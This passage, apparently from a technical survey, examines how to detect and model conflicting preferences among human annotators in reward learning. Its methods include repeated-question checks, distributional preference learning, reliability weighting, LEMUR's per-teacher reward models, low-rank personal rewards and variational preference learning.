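The calculation assumes that the mistakes in a teacher's two answers are independent. If teachers remember their first answer and repeat it, they look more reliable than they are, and the estimate of conflict comes out too high. If self-agreement would have been 70% without memory, c is 25% rather than 34%.

It also assumes that all teachers are equally reliable. Suppose half the teachers share one goal and never err, while the other half guess. Average self-agreement is 75%, and average agreement between teachers is 62.5%. The formula returns 25% conflict, although there is none. The developer can avoid this by calculating how often each two teachers, i and j, should agree if they share a goal:

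$$b_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(2s_i-1)(2s_j-1)}$$

For a perfect teacher and a guesser, this gives 50%, which is what we would see. But it requires a good estimate of each person's self-agreement, and 20 repeats per person are too few for that.

Differences in difficulty between pairs don't create false conflict, because a hard pair lowers both kinds of agreement equally. But they can hide real conflict. Suppose self-agreement is 92% on half the pairs and 72% on the other half, and two teachers have opposed goals on all the harder pairs and none of the easier ones. The true c is then 50%, but the averages are still 82% for self-agreement and 60% for agreement between the teachers.

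The most serious limitation of asking annotators the same question twice is that it detects only random mistakes. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will misunderstand them again. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), annotators put a conversation into one category when they should have checked it against each category separately. They also flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, which the rules excluded. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each would still be consistent with their own earlier answers.

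A high c therefore shows stable disagreement, but the developer still has to find out whether it comes from conflicting goals. The developer can ask a few teachers for their reasons, rewrite the instructions and collect new labels on the contested pairs. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably misunderstanding. Most disagreement did disappear when OpenAI's researchers talked over their comparisons of summaries. Disagreement that remains after everyone has understood the question is much better evidence of conflicting goals.

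### Predicting held-out answers

Agreement rates can reveal stable disagreement, but they don't show whether a reward model could learn it. To test that, the developer sets aside some of each teacher's answers, then trains one pooled model on all the remaining answers and a separate model on each teacher's remaining answers. If the separate models predict the held-out answers better, knowing which teacher answered helps predict the answer.

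With the rates in the worked example, a perfect model of each teacher would predict 90% of that teacher's answers, since 10% are random mistakes. The best possible pooled model would predict the majority's choice on every pair. It would be right about 72% of the time if every pair split 78 to 22, and 63% of the time if all the conflict came from pairs that split evenly.

Each separate model has so little data that it rarely gets close to its ceiling, so it can lose to the pooled model even when conflict is severe. As a control, the developer can shuffle the teachers' codes and train the same number of models on equally small sets. If the models trained with the real codes do better than those trained with shuffled codes, teachers differ in ways a model can learn, even if the pooled model beats both. The developer should compare the number of correct predictions as well as the losses, because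 a separate model can achieve a lower loss just by learning that its teacher makes more mistakes.

Harm ratings give some evidence that models can learn such differences. Li and colleagues found that fitting safety models to individual people's judgements significantly improved predictions of those judgements across several models and methods.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of disagreement in two datasets that kept several people's labels for each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored every response from 1 to 5. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual annotations from the datasets' creators and published them.

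"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair of responses diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all of them had only slight preferences. This was true of 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. Its authors developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labeled the causes in another 50 diverging pairs from each, sometimes giving one pair several causes.

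| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model claims it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
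| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response that are hard to spot or weigh | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but neither dataset's analysis includes repeated pairs, and they inferred the causes by reading the responses. Pairs that annotators agree on often differ in length too, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused a disagreement. The overall rate of disagreement doesn't settle the question either, because four annotators with the same goal and a 10% error rate would split on about a third of pairs. Better evidence comes from the 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 where one annotator considered the first response significantly better and another considered the second significantly better, since careless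 mistakes are less likely to produce strong preferences in both directions.

### Confident scores on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models give contested responses similar scores, which would let developers spot the conflict from the scores alone. They used models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores rated contested responses nearly as far apart as agreed ones. The average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86.

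They also tested whether a small gap in scores could identify strongly contested pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random contested pair above a random uncontested one, so 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two much larger public models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Training on every individual label instead of the aggregated ones didn't help.

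Using a language model as the judge also hides the conflict. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge picked the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators, a seemingly obvious way to remove mistakes, reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They argue that many labels aren't preferences, because people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot.

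Some of the researchers' evidence that people rate inconsistently is good. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The overall rate of inconsistency is less certain. In the main analysis of PRISM, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 near-identical pairs, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they differed by that much in 55% of 43,933 pairs. Scores also vary more easily than choices, so someone whose ratings drift may still pick the same response every time.

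The 18.6% figure comes from a different measure, which doesn't use repeated answers. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random set of that rater's ratings. They treat a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency, but the prompts in a theme differ in how harmful they are, because Li and colleagues had deliberately generated prompts at many levels of harm. A rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question about self-harm from a request for instructions gets a higher ratio than one who gives every question about self-harm a 90.

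The size of the effect is also unclear. The researchers split the raters at the median, so the filter removes half of them. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The published figure is close to 28 of 150, which suggests that the researchers added the two counts. PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the verdict.

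The raters with high ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as directional bias in unreliable answers. It could equally reflect a conflict between strict and permissive raters, in which case the filter resolves the conflict by removing one side. A test with repeated prompts would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting improves a reward model.

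### Distributional preference learning

Many existing datasets have no teacher codes or repeats. Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, looks for hidden context in ordinary pooled comparisons. The reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In the simplest version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which the model learns. When a teacher prefers a to b, the loss is

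$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The fraction divides the difference in means by the combined spread. If a's mean is 2 points higher and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance of choosing a is 92%. If both standard deviations are 4, it is 64%. The model can therefore fit contradictory choices about a response by increasing its standard deviation, without moving its mean. A second version, called categorical, gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced utilities.

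To measure hidden context in the whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of variation in utility that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

An r² of 1 means that the response completely determines its utility. In the gait example, the true r² is only 0.14, because the mean utilities of the three gaits vary much less than the teachers' opinions of the fast and slow gaits.

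They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, first separately and then merged. This 2023 work used models from that time, so the rates below are no guide to current systems.

| Training data | r², bell curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, merged | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Merging the data lowered r² in both versions of the method, so the method detected the mixture without knowing which instruction applied to which comparison. But no single value of r² marks a conflict. The categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same value the bell-curve version gave for the merged data. A developer therefore needs to compare the result with r² from a similar dataset that lacks the suspected conflict.

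They also gave these models the same jailbreak test as the ordinary reward models. The cautious variants below rank each response by the first percentile of its score distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution.

| Model trained on merged data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
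| Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores for each response made the results worse when the researchers ranked responses by their mean scores. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, which penalises responses that people judged well by one standard and badly by the other. Even the best cautious model preferred the harmful answer more than three times as often as the ordinary model trained on harmlessness alone, which did so 3.7% of the time.

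Caution is suitable when one side of a disagreement is concerned about danger, but it can be a bad rule elsewhere. In the college-aid chatbot, it would penalise information about the Pell Grant twice, once because the majority mildly dislikes it and again because opinions vary widely.

The method also can't separate conflict from mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as one kind of hidden context, so careless answers widen the ranges too. Different populations can produce identical comparisons, so the estimated ranges depend partly on the assumed shape of the curve. The loss treats the utilities of the two responses as independent, although someone who likes one long answer probably likes the next.

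Zhang and colleagues later tested the bell-curve loss on real disagreement. On MultiPref, a model trained with it detected strongly contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.55 and predicted only 53% of annotators' preferences, compared with 66% for an ordinary model. Their own version uses all the labels on each pair, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences, and allows the utilities of two responses to be correlated. These changes restored the accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.65.

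Such a detector is too weak to sort pairs automatically, but it can help a developer decide which ones to read. Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and another 8 had several valid readings.

### Teachers who share a goal but differ in reliability

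If the checks point to mistakes, the developer can give more weight to reliable teachers. The usual way is to keep one utility function and give each teacher a separate β:

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[\,u(x)-u(y)\,]\big)$$

A comparison from a teacher with a higher βᵢ then has more influence on u, and one from a teacher with βᵢ = 0 has none.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) estimate β by giving every teacher the same pair of options, where the better option is known. Suppose one teacher picks it 90% of the time and another 70%. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85. Each equals that teacher's β times the same utility gap, so the first teacher's β is 2.6 times the second's, whatever the gap is. The method requires many answers from each teacher to one pair, or to pairs with the same utility gap.

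Once a system has estimates of β, it can choose whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues describe a program that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are more relevant. One professor guesses, one is barely better than chance, and one is nearly always right. At each step, the program either recommends a conference or asks a particular professor to compare two types of paper. It chooses between these actions by planning several steps ahead. Across 20 simulated tasks, the program earned more reward than programs that asked questions on a fixed schedule. When it couldn't choose the professor, it usually failed to find the best conference.

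The most accurate professor isn't always the most useful to ask, because only a professor who sometimes makes mistakes reveals anything about how large a difference is.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) predicts each person's β from information about that person, such as age or gender, instead of estimating each β separately. The method alternates between improving the reward and improving this prediction. It must fix part of the formula for β in advance, because otherwise the data couldn't distinguish a solution from one in which the reward and every β had the opposite sign.

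### When reliability models misread conflict

All these methods assume that teachers have the same utility function. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and leave conflicting values outside their work. If the assumption is false, the model can account for a teacher who wants something else only by lowering that teacher's β.

In the gait example, both groups answer without error. Suppose we fit one utility function with a separate, non-negative β for each group. The best fit gives group A a very high β and group B a β of zero. The reward then follows the 60% in group A completely, and the answers of the 40% in group B have no effect on it. The average loss falls from 0.675 in the pooled model to 0.277, so the developer would see a large improvement.

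If β can be negative, the model fits the data perfectly, but the result is worse for group B. Their β becomes strongly negative, so each time they choose the slow gait, their choice counts as evidence that the fast gait is better. Liu and colleagues interpret a zero or negative value as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". When β depends on demographic traits, a whole age group could receive that description because its members want something different.

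Partial conflict has the same effect, but milder. A teacher who errs 10% of the time and whose goals oppose the learned reward on 34% of pairs gives answers that match the reward about 63% of the time. If all utility gaps are equal, the model gives this teacher about a quarter of the β it gives an equally careful teacher whose goals match the reward.

Showing a teacher the same pair twice can expose this mistake. Someone who really erred 37% of the time would repeat their earlier answer only 53% of the time, but this teacher repeats it 82% of the time. A developer should therefore estimate reliability from repeated pairs, or from questions with a known correct answer, before weighting teachers by how often they agree with each other.

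Freedman and colleagues warn that when a system chooses whom to ask, biased estimates of β could lead it to ask some groups less often and exclude their perspectives. It would then collect few of the answers that could correct those estimates, which could make the error permanent.

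## Learning a separate reward model for each teacher

Weighting teachers by reliability still gives everyone the same reward model. If the teachers' goals conflict and the developer has recorded who made each comparison, a more direct remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each teacher's comparisons. Disagreements between teachers then no longer look like mistakes.

The developer minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss on each teacher's comparisons separately. Every response then gets a list of scores instead of one:

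$$\mathbf{r}(x) = \big(r_1(x),\, r_2(x),\, \ldots,\, r_n(x)\big)$$

Suppose the teachers in the gait example choose by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5. With enough comparisons, the learned scores for the fast, medium and slow gaits approach 5, 4 and 0 for group A, and 0, 4 and 5 for group B. These separate scores show that each group likes the medium gait nearly as much as its favourite, which a single score per gait can't show.

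Fitting a separate reward model to each teacher doesn't recover everything about their preferences. If teachers never err, their comparisons reveal only how they rank the gaits, so the medium gait's score could be anywhere between each group's best and worst. Each teacher's scores also have their own zero and scale, since more consistent answers produce larger gaps between scores. And when the teachers' rewards conflict, one policy can't maximise them all, so somebody still has to choose a trade-off.

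### How LEMUR works

LEMUR, the method of Adikari and colleagues, applies this idea to simulated robots. It trains the reward models and the policies together.

The robot first explores without a teacher for 50,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the task. It earns more reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state in the robot's memory. Exploration gives the teachers varied behaviour to compare, which random movements would not.

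Each teacher then compares 200 to 500 pairs of 50-step clips. A small neural network learns from that teacher's answers alone, and the networks share no parameters. Later sessions add more comparisons, but the clips always come from the exploration phase, so the teachers never judge the trained policies' behavior.

The networks don't output a teacher's score directly. Each task has hidden reward components, such as speed and effort, and teacher j's utility is a weighted sum of them with weights ωⱼ. The network estimates the components. For each comparison, LEMUR draws slightly different weights ω from a distribution centred on ωⱼ, and the teacher answers according to those. The model is then

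$$P_j(a \succ b \mid \omega) = \sigma\big(\omega \cdot [R_j(a) - R_j(b)]\big)$$

where Rⱼ(a) lists the estimated components of clip a, added up over its steps. Answers under one fixed set of weights constrain only one combination of the components, so varying the weights reveals more about each of them. For a teacher who puts 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on effort, the weight on speed varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

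The policies learn partly from past experience, which LEMUR keeps in a shared replay buffer. Each step in the buffer has one reward per teacher. Updating the reward models makes these rewards out of date, so LEMUR then recalculates all of them.

LEMUR trains six policies with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that can reuse old experience. Each policy maximises its own weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. The weights start evenly spaced between the teachers, and a search procedure adjusts them during training. LEMUR alternates between comparing clips and training policies until the budget runs out. Each user can then pick one of the six policies.

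### The comparison with pooled data

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks, each with two scripted teachers. The weights below define the teachers' goals.

| Task | Reward components | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | progress to the pad, landing, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | 0.6, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | speed, jump height, energy | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
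| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | speed, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | task progress, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |

By these weights, the two lunar-lander teachers agree about landing and differ over which engine should use less fuel. The paper instead describes the first teacher as wanting precise landings and the second as wanting to save fuel.

The pooled agent trained one policy on a single reward model fitted to both teachers' labels. It used the same labels and number of training steps as LEMUR, so its reward model learned from twice as many comparisons as each of LEMUR's. But its returns (total true utility per episode) stayed flat and low on all four tasks. LEMUR came closer than any other method to an "oracle", the same agent trained on the teachers' true utilities.

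LEMUR also continued to perform well as the teachers' preferences diverged. On the cheetah task, the researchers changed one teacher's weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.25, then to 0.9 and 0.1, and reversed them for the other teacher. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, LEMUR stayed above 0.9 throughout. On the hopper task, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the original teachers and 86–97% with more opposed ones. Using three or four teachers on the cheetah task didn't cause problems either.

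These tests compared LEMUR only with the oracle, so they don't show whether its advantage over pooling grows with conflict. A test in which the teachers nearly agreed also lacked a comparison with pooling. A pooled agent should do well there, and if it had failed, conflict couldn't have been the reason.

Training one policy per teacher and averaging the policies' parameters might produce a compromise with less compute. Adikari and colleagues tried this on the cheetah task, with two policies that started from the same parameters.

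| Share of parameters from B's policy | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The even blend was the worst for both teachers. Averaging can work for language models fine-tuned from a common starting point, because their parameters stay close enough together. The parameters of these two policies had probably moved too far apart.

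In a small test, the researchers themselves served as the teachers. One preferred fast running and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. A policy trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's crouched and covered less ground. The researchers judged LEMUR's policy to be a balance of the two. The test shows that the procedure can work with human answers, but it included no pooled agent for comparison, and the teachers knew both the task and the method.

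### Other explanations for the pooled agent's failure

The four-task comparison looks like strong evidence against pooling, but the agents differed in other ways too.

The scoring favours LEMUR. For each teacher, the paper reports the best recent episode from any policy in the set, and LEMUR has six policies while the pooled agent has one. The best episodes for the two teachers can come from different policies. In the gait example, a set with one robot that always walks fast and another that always walks slowly would score a perfect 1 for both groups, though neither robot suits everyone. The scoring therefore inflates the gap between LEMUR and the pooled agent, but it doesn't explain why the pooled agent barely improved during training.

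Another baseline kept the two teachers' comparisons separate, fitted a reward model to each set, and trained a single policy on the average of the two rewards. It also failed. Averaging separately learned rewards is sensible because, in the gait example, it would rank the medium gait first. If merging the labels had caused the failure, this baseline should have done better.

Adikari and colleagues attribute both agents' failure to combining conflicting rewards into one number. But in another experiment on the cheetah task, LEMUR did about as well as usual when all six of its policies maximised the same combined reward, which put two thirds of the weight on the less satisfied teacher. Unlike LEMUR, neither failed agent had a group of policies that learn from one another's experience. Removing the shared buffer from LEMUR hurt its performance more than removing relabelling or exploration did,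 so sharing experience may explain much of its lead.

The cheetah teachers may also have mostly agreed. In the table of blended policies, teacher B's return is between 61% and 64% of teacher A's in every row, so a policy that is better for one is nearly always better for the other. The weights imply that speed contributed about 4,000 points to the best two blends and effort subtracted about 200. Both teachers therefore mostly rewarded speed, although the paper describes B as preferring slow, efficient movement. Effort may have mattered more in the exploration clips that the teachers compared. Still, conflict does not convincingly explain a complete failure to learn on this task.

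PbMORL, an earlier method that pools both teachers' labels into one reward model, gives a fairer comparison because it also trains six policies. The table compares the two methods on hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies matches or beats, measured from a fixed bad outcome. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the learned rewards and the teachers' true utilities, which the paper doesn't report for the lunar lander.

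| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | Reward correlation, LEMUR | Reward correlation, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 11,000 ± 300 | 10,900 ± 600 | | |
| Hopper | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Drawer | 2.4 ± 1.0 million | 3.0 ± 2.3 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

On three of the four tasks, the two methods are within one standard deviation of each other on hypervolume. The exception is the hopper, where the pooled reward model was also much less accurate. The hopper result is the paper's best evidence for separate reward models. Hypervolume is not very informative on the drawer task, where a single-policy method that failed to close the drawer scored higher on average than LEMUR. On the cheetah task, the researchers also scored each method's best single policy for both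 teachers together, giving the less satisfied teacher two thirds of the weight. LEMUR scored 4,886, compared with 3,313 for PbMORL.

It is also unclear whether the pooled agent's labels conflicted at all. According to the paper, the pooled agent used the same kind of reward model and the same labels as LEMUR, and each label came with the weights behind it. Suppose clip a has one more unit of speed than clip b but costs 1.2 more units of effort. A teacher who puts a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on effort prefers a by 0.12, and one with the weights reversed prefers b by 0.32. A model given the weights can fit both answers with one estimate of each clip's speed and effort. The teacher's goal is then no longer hidden context, and pooling is an advantage because all the labels help to estimate the same components.

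The paper doesn't make clear whether the pooled model received the weights. If it did, it wasn't pooled in the sense that matters for ordinary preference data. The paper doesn't state which weights were used to combine the model's components into a single reward for training the policy. One appendix describes teachers answering under fixed weights, while other appendices describe weights that vary from one comparison to the next.

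Real teachers don't supply such weights. Adikari and colleagues also ran LEMUR with ordinary reward models, which aren't given the weights, and it still learned good compromises on the cheetah task, though its results were somewhat worse and varied more. The experiment lacks a matching agent that has the same six policies, shared buffer and ordinary reward models but pools the labels. Any difference between the two agents would come from pooling.

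### The cost of full separation

LEMUR needs a full set of comparisons from each teacher. On the cheetah task, it used 3,900 per teacher by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies. Judging language is harder than judging a runner with two reward components. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimate that learning separate language-model rewards typically takes thousands of data points per user.

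Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the choice between pooled and separate reward models as a trade-off between bias and variance. Pooling biases each teacher's estimated reward towards what the other teachers want. Separate models remove that bias, but each has less data. If 40 teachers each supply 1,000 comparisons, a pooled model learns from all 40,000 and each separate model from 1,000. The separate model's random error is then about six times as large as that of a pooled model with the same number of parameters.

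If teachers agree, learning separate reward models brings no benefit to offset the extra error. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in this case, a model that can tell users apart will generally need more examples to reach the same accuracy as one that can't.

### Sharing features between teachers

A middle course is to learn a common description of the responses from everyone's data, and to keep only a few numbers separate for each teacher:

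$$r_i(x) = w_i \cdot \phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x), \qquad P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot [\phi(x) - \phi(y)]\big)$$

Here φ is a neural network that turns a response into J features, and wᵢ lists how much teacher i values each feature. Papers call this a low-rank model because the table of every teacher's log-odds on every pair of responses is the product of two much smaller tables, one with J weights per teacher and one with J feature differences per pair.

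The gait example has this form, with speed and posture as the features. The pooled linear model gave posture almost no weight, although both groups value it equally. Fitting separate weights for each group can recover both the agreement about posture and the disagreement about speed when teachers sometimes err.

If a language model represents each response with 4,096 numbers, separate final layers for 1,000 teachers would need about 4.1 million weights. If the teachers shared six features instead, the total would be about 31,000, and each new teacher would add only six weights.

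Park and colleagues first fit the shared features and all the teachers' weights together. For a new teacher, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which is a small logistic regression when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their guarantees require the original teachers' weights to be diverse enough to cover every direction in the feature space. If none of those teachers cared whether a text works with a screen reader, the features might not represent it, and then the model couldn't learn that preference from a blind user, however many answers they gave.

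The developer has to take into account which teacher gave each preference while learning the features. When Barreto and colleagues added personal weights to a reward model trained on pooled data, the resulting model predicted new users' preferences no better than the pooled model alone. A model of the same size that used the teachers' identities to learn its features did much better.

Fitting features and weights together is less stable than ordinary reward learning, because the formula multiplies two unknowns. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their results varied a lot between runs unless training started from a matrix factorisation of the raw answers and penalised large weights. The features also aren't unique, because doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves the predictions unchanged, as do many ways of mixing features together and adjusting the weights to match.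 A learned feature therefore doesn't have to correspond to any value a person would recognise, though some in their experiments resembled familiar contrasts such as formal and informal.

They also needed several people to judge the same pairs, which most public datasets don't provide. PRISM, the dataset of people's chatbot ratings, had no such overlap, so they used language models to generate 50 users' preferences for each prompt.

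*LoRe* (2025) uses the same formula and learns a new user's weights from a few examples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extends it to analyse what users have in common separately from how they differ.

Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a person's reward from known traits such as age and education:

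$$r(c, x) = c^{\top}\,\Theta\,\phi(x)$$

where c lists the traits and Θ is a table of weights with one row per trait and one column per feature. With 20 traits and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920 entries. If it has rank 3, about 12,300 numbers are enough to describe it, and the bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one shrinks by a factor of about 2.6. A new user doesn't have to compare anything. The drawback is that traits may predict little, as with the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

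### More teachers or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues also work out how a developer should spend a fixed number of labels. Suppose m people, drawn at random from the population, make n comparisons each. For a fixed model and large m, their bound on the difference between the training loss and the true loss over the whole population is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

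V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, V_between measures how much the average loss varies across people, and g depends on how certain the bound has to be. Increasing n shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so with 40 people, some error remains however many comparisons each person makes.

If the two kinds of variation are equal, replacing 40 people who make 1,000 comparisons each with 400 who make 100 each cuts the bound to about a third of its value. The bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. But the bound applies to a model that is already fixed, and nobody can estimate six personal weights from one answer. A developer who wants to learn such weights should recruit as many people as possible while still getting enough comparisons from each to estimate them.

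### Inferring a new teacher's reward

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the separate fit for each new teacher with a trained network. As *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes it, an encoder reads some of a person's past comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. A decoder then takes a response together with z and outputs a reward. Training maximises

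$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_i)}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i} \log \sigma\big(r(x,z) - r(y,z)\big)\Big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is higher when z helps predict the person's choices. The second, weighted by η, keeps the distribution q close to a standard bell curve unless the person's answers justify a change. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), the encoder's input can be as simple as the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses.

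VPL can turn back into a pooled model without anyone noticing. The encoder may give everyone nearly the same z, after which the decoder learns to ignore it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this problem, called posterior collapse, and checks for it by reversing all of a person's choices, as if they came from someone with the opposite preferences, and running the encoder again. If the mean of z hardly moves, z contains no information about the person. A developer using VPL should run this check before claiming that a system is personalised.

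*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the low-rank formula with an encoder. The encoder takes a small set of a new user's comparisons and infers a distribution over that user's weights on the shared features.

Another approach gives a transformer a person's comparisons as input, and the transformer predicts that person's next choice without changing its parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves a limit for a simple transformer with one linear-attention layer. Such a model multiplies each of the person's choices by the difference in features between the two responses, averages the results, and then applies a linear rule it learned from other people.

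The average flattens out as preferences get stronger, so a linear rule that is right for a weak preference underestimates a strong one, however many answers it uses. Suppose the two responses always differ by one unit on a single feature, and let θ be the person's weight on it. The average is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. A linear rule that is right for the person with θ = 1 estimates the other person's weight at 2.1 instead of 4. It predicts that that person will pick their favourite 89% of the time, when they actually do so 98% of the time.

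Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers. Their proof doesn't support such a broad claim. Under their own assumptions, a logistic regression on the same choices would recover the person's weights with enough data, so the limit comes from the linear rule, not the choices.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to answer. In a standard model of decision-making, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and

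$$\text{utility gap} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

where a choice counts as +1 or −1 and time is in the model's own units. Dividing by the response time undoes the flattening. But the averages require repeated answers to the same question, and the theory gets them from several people who share exactly the same reward. People may also answer slowly because a text is long or the phone rings.

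### How many answers a new teacher has to give

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their low-rank method, PReF, with VPL and with PAL, which represents each person as a point and scores responses by their distance from it. Language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. The researchers call their measure AUROC in the text but a win rate in the table.

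| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

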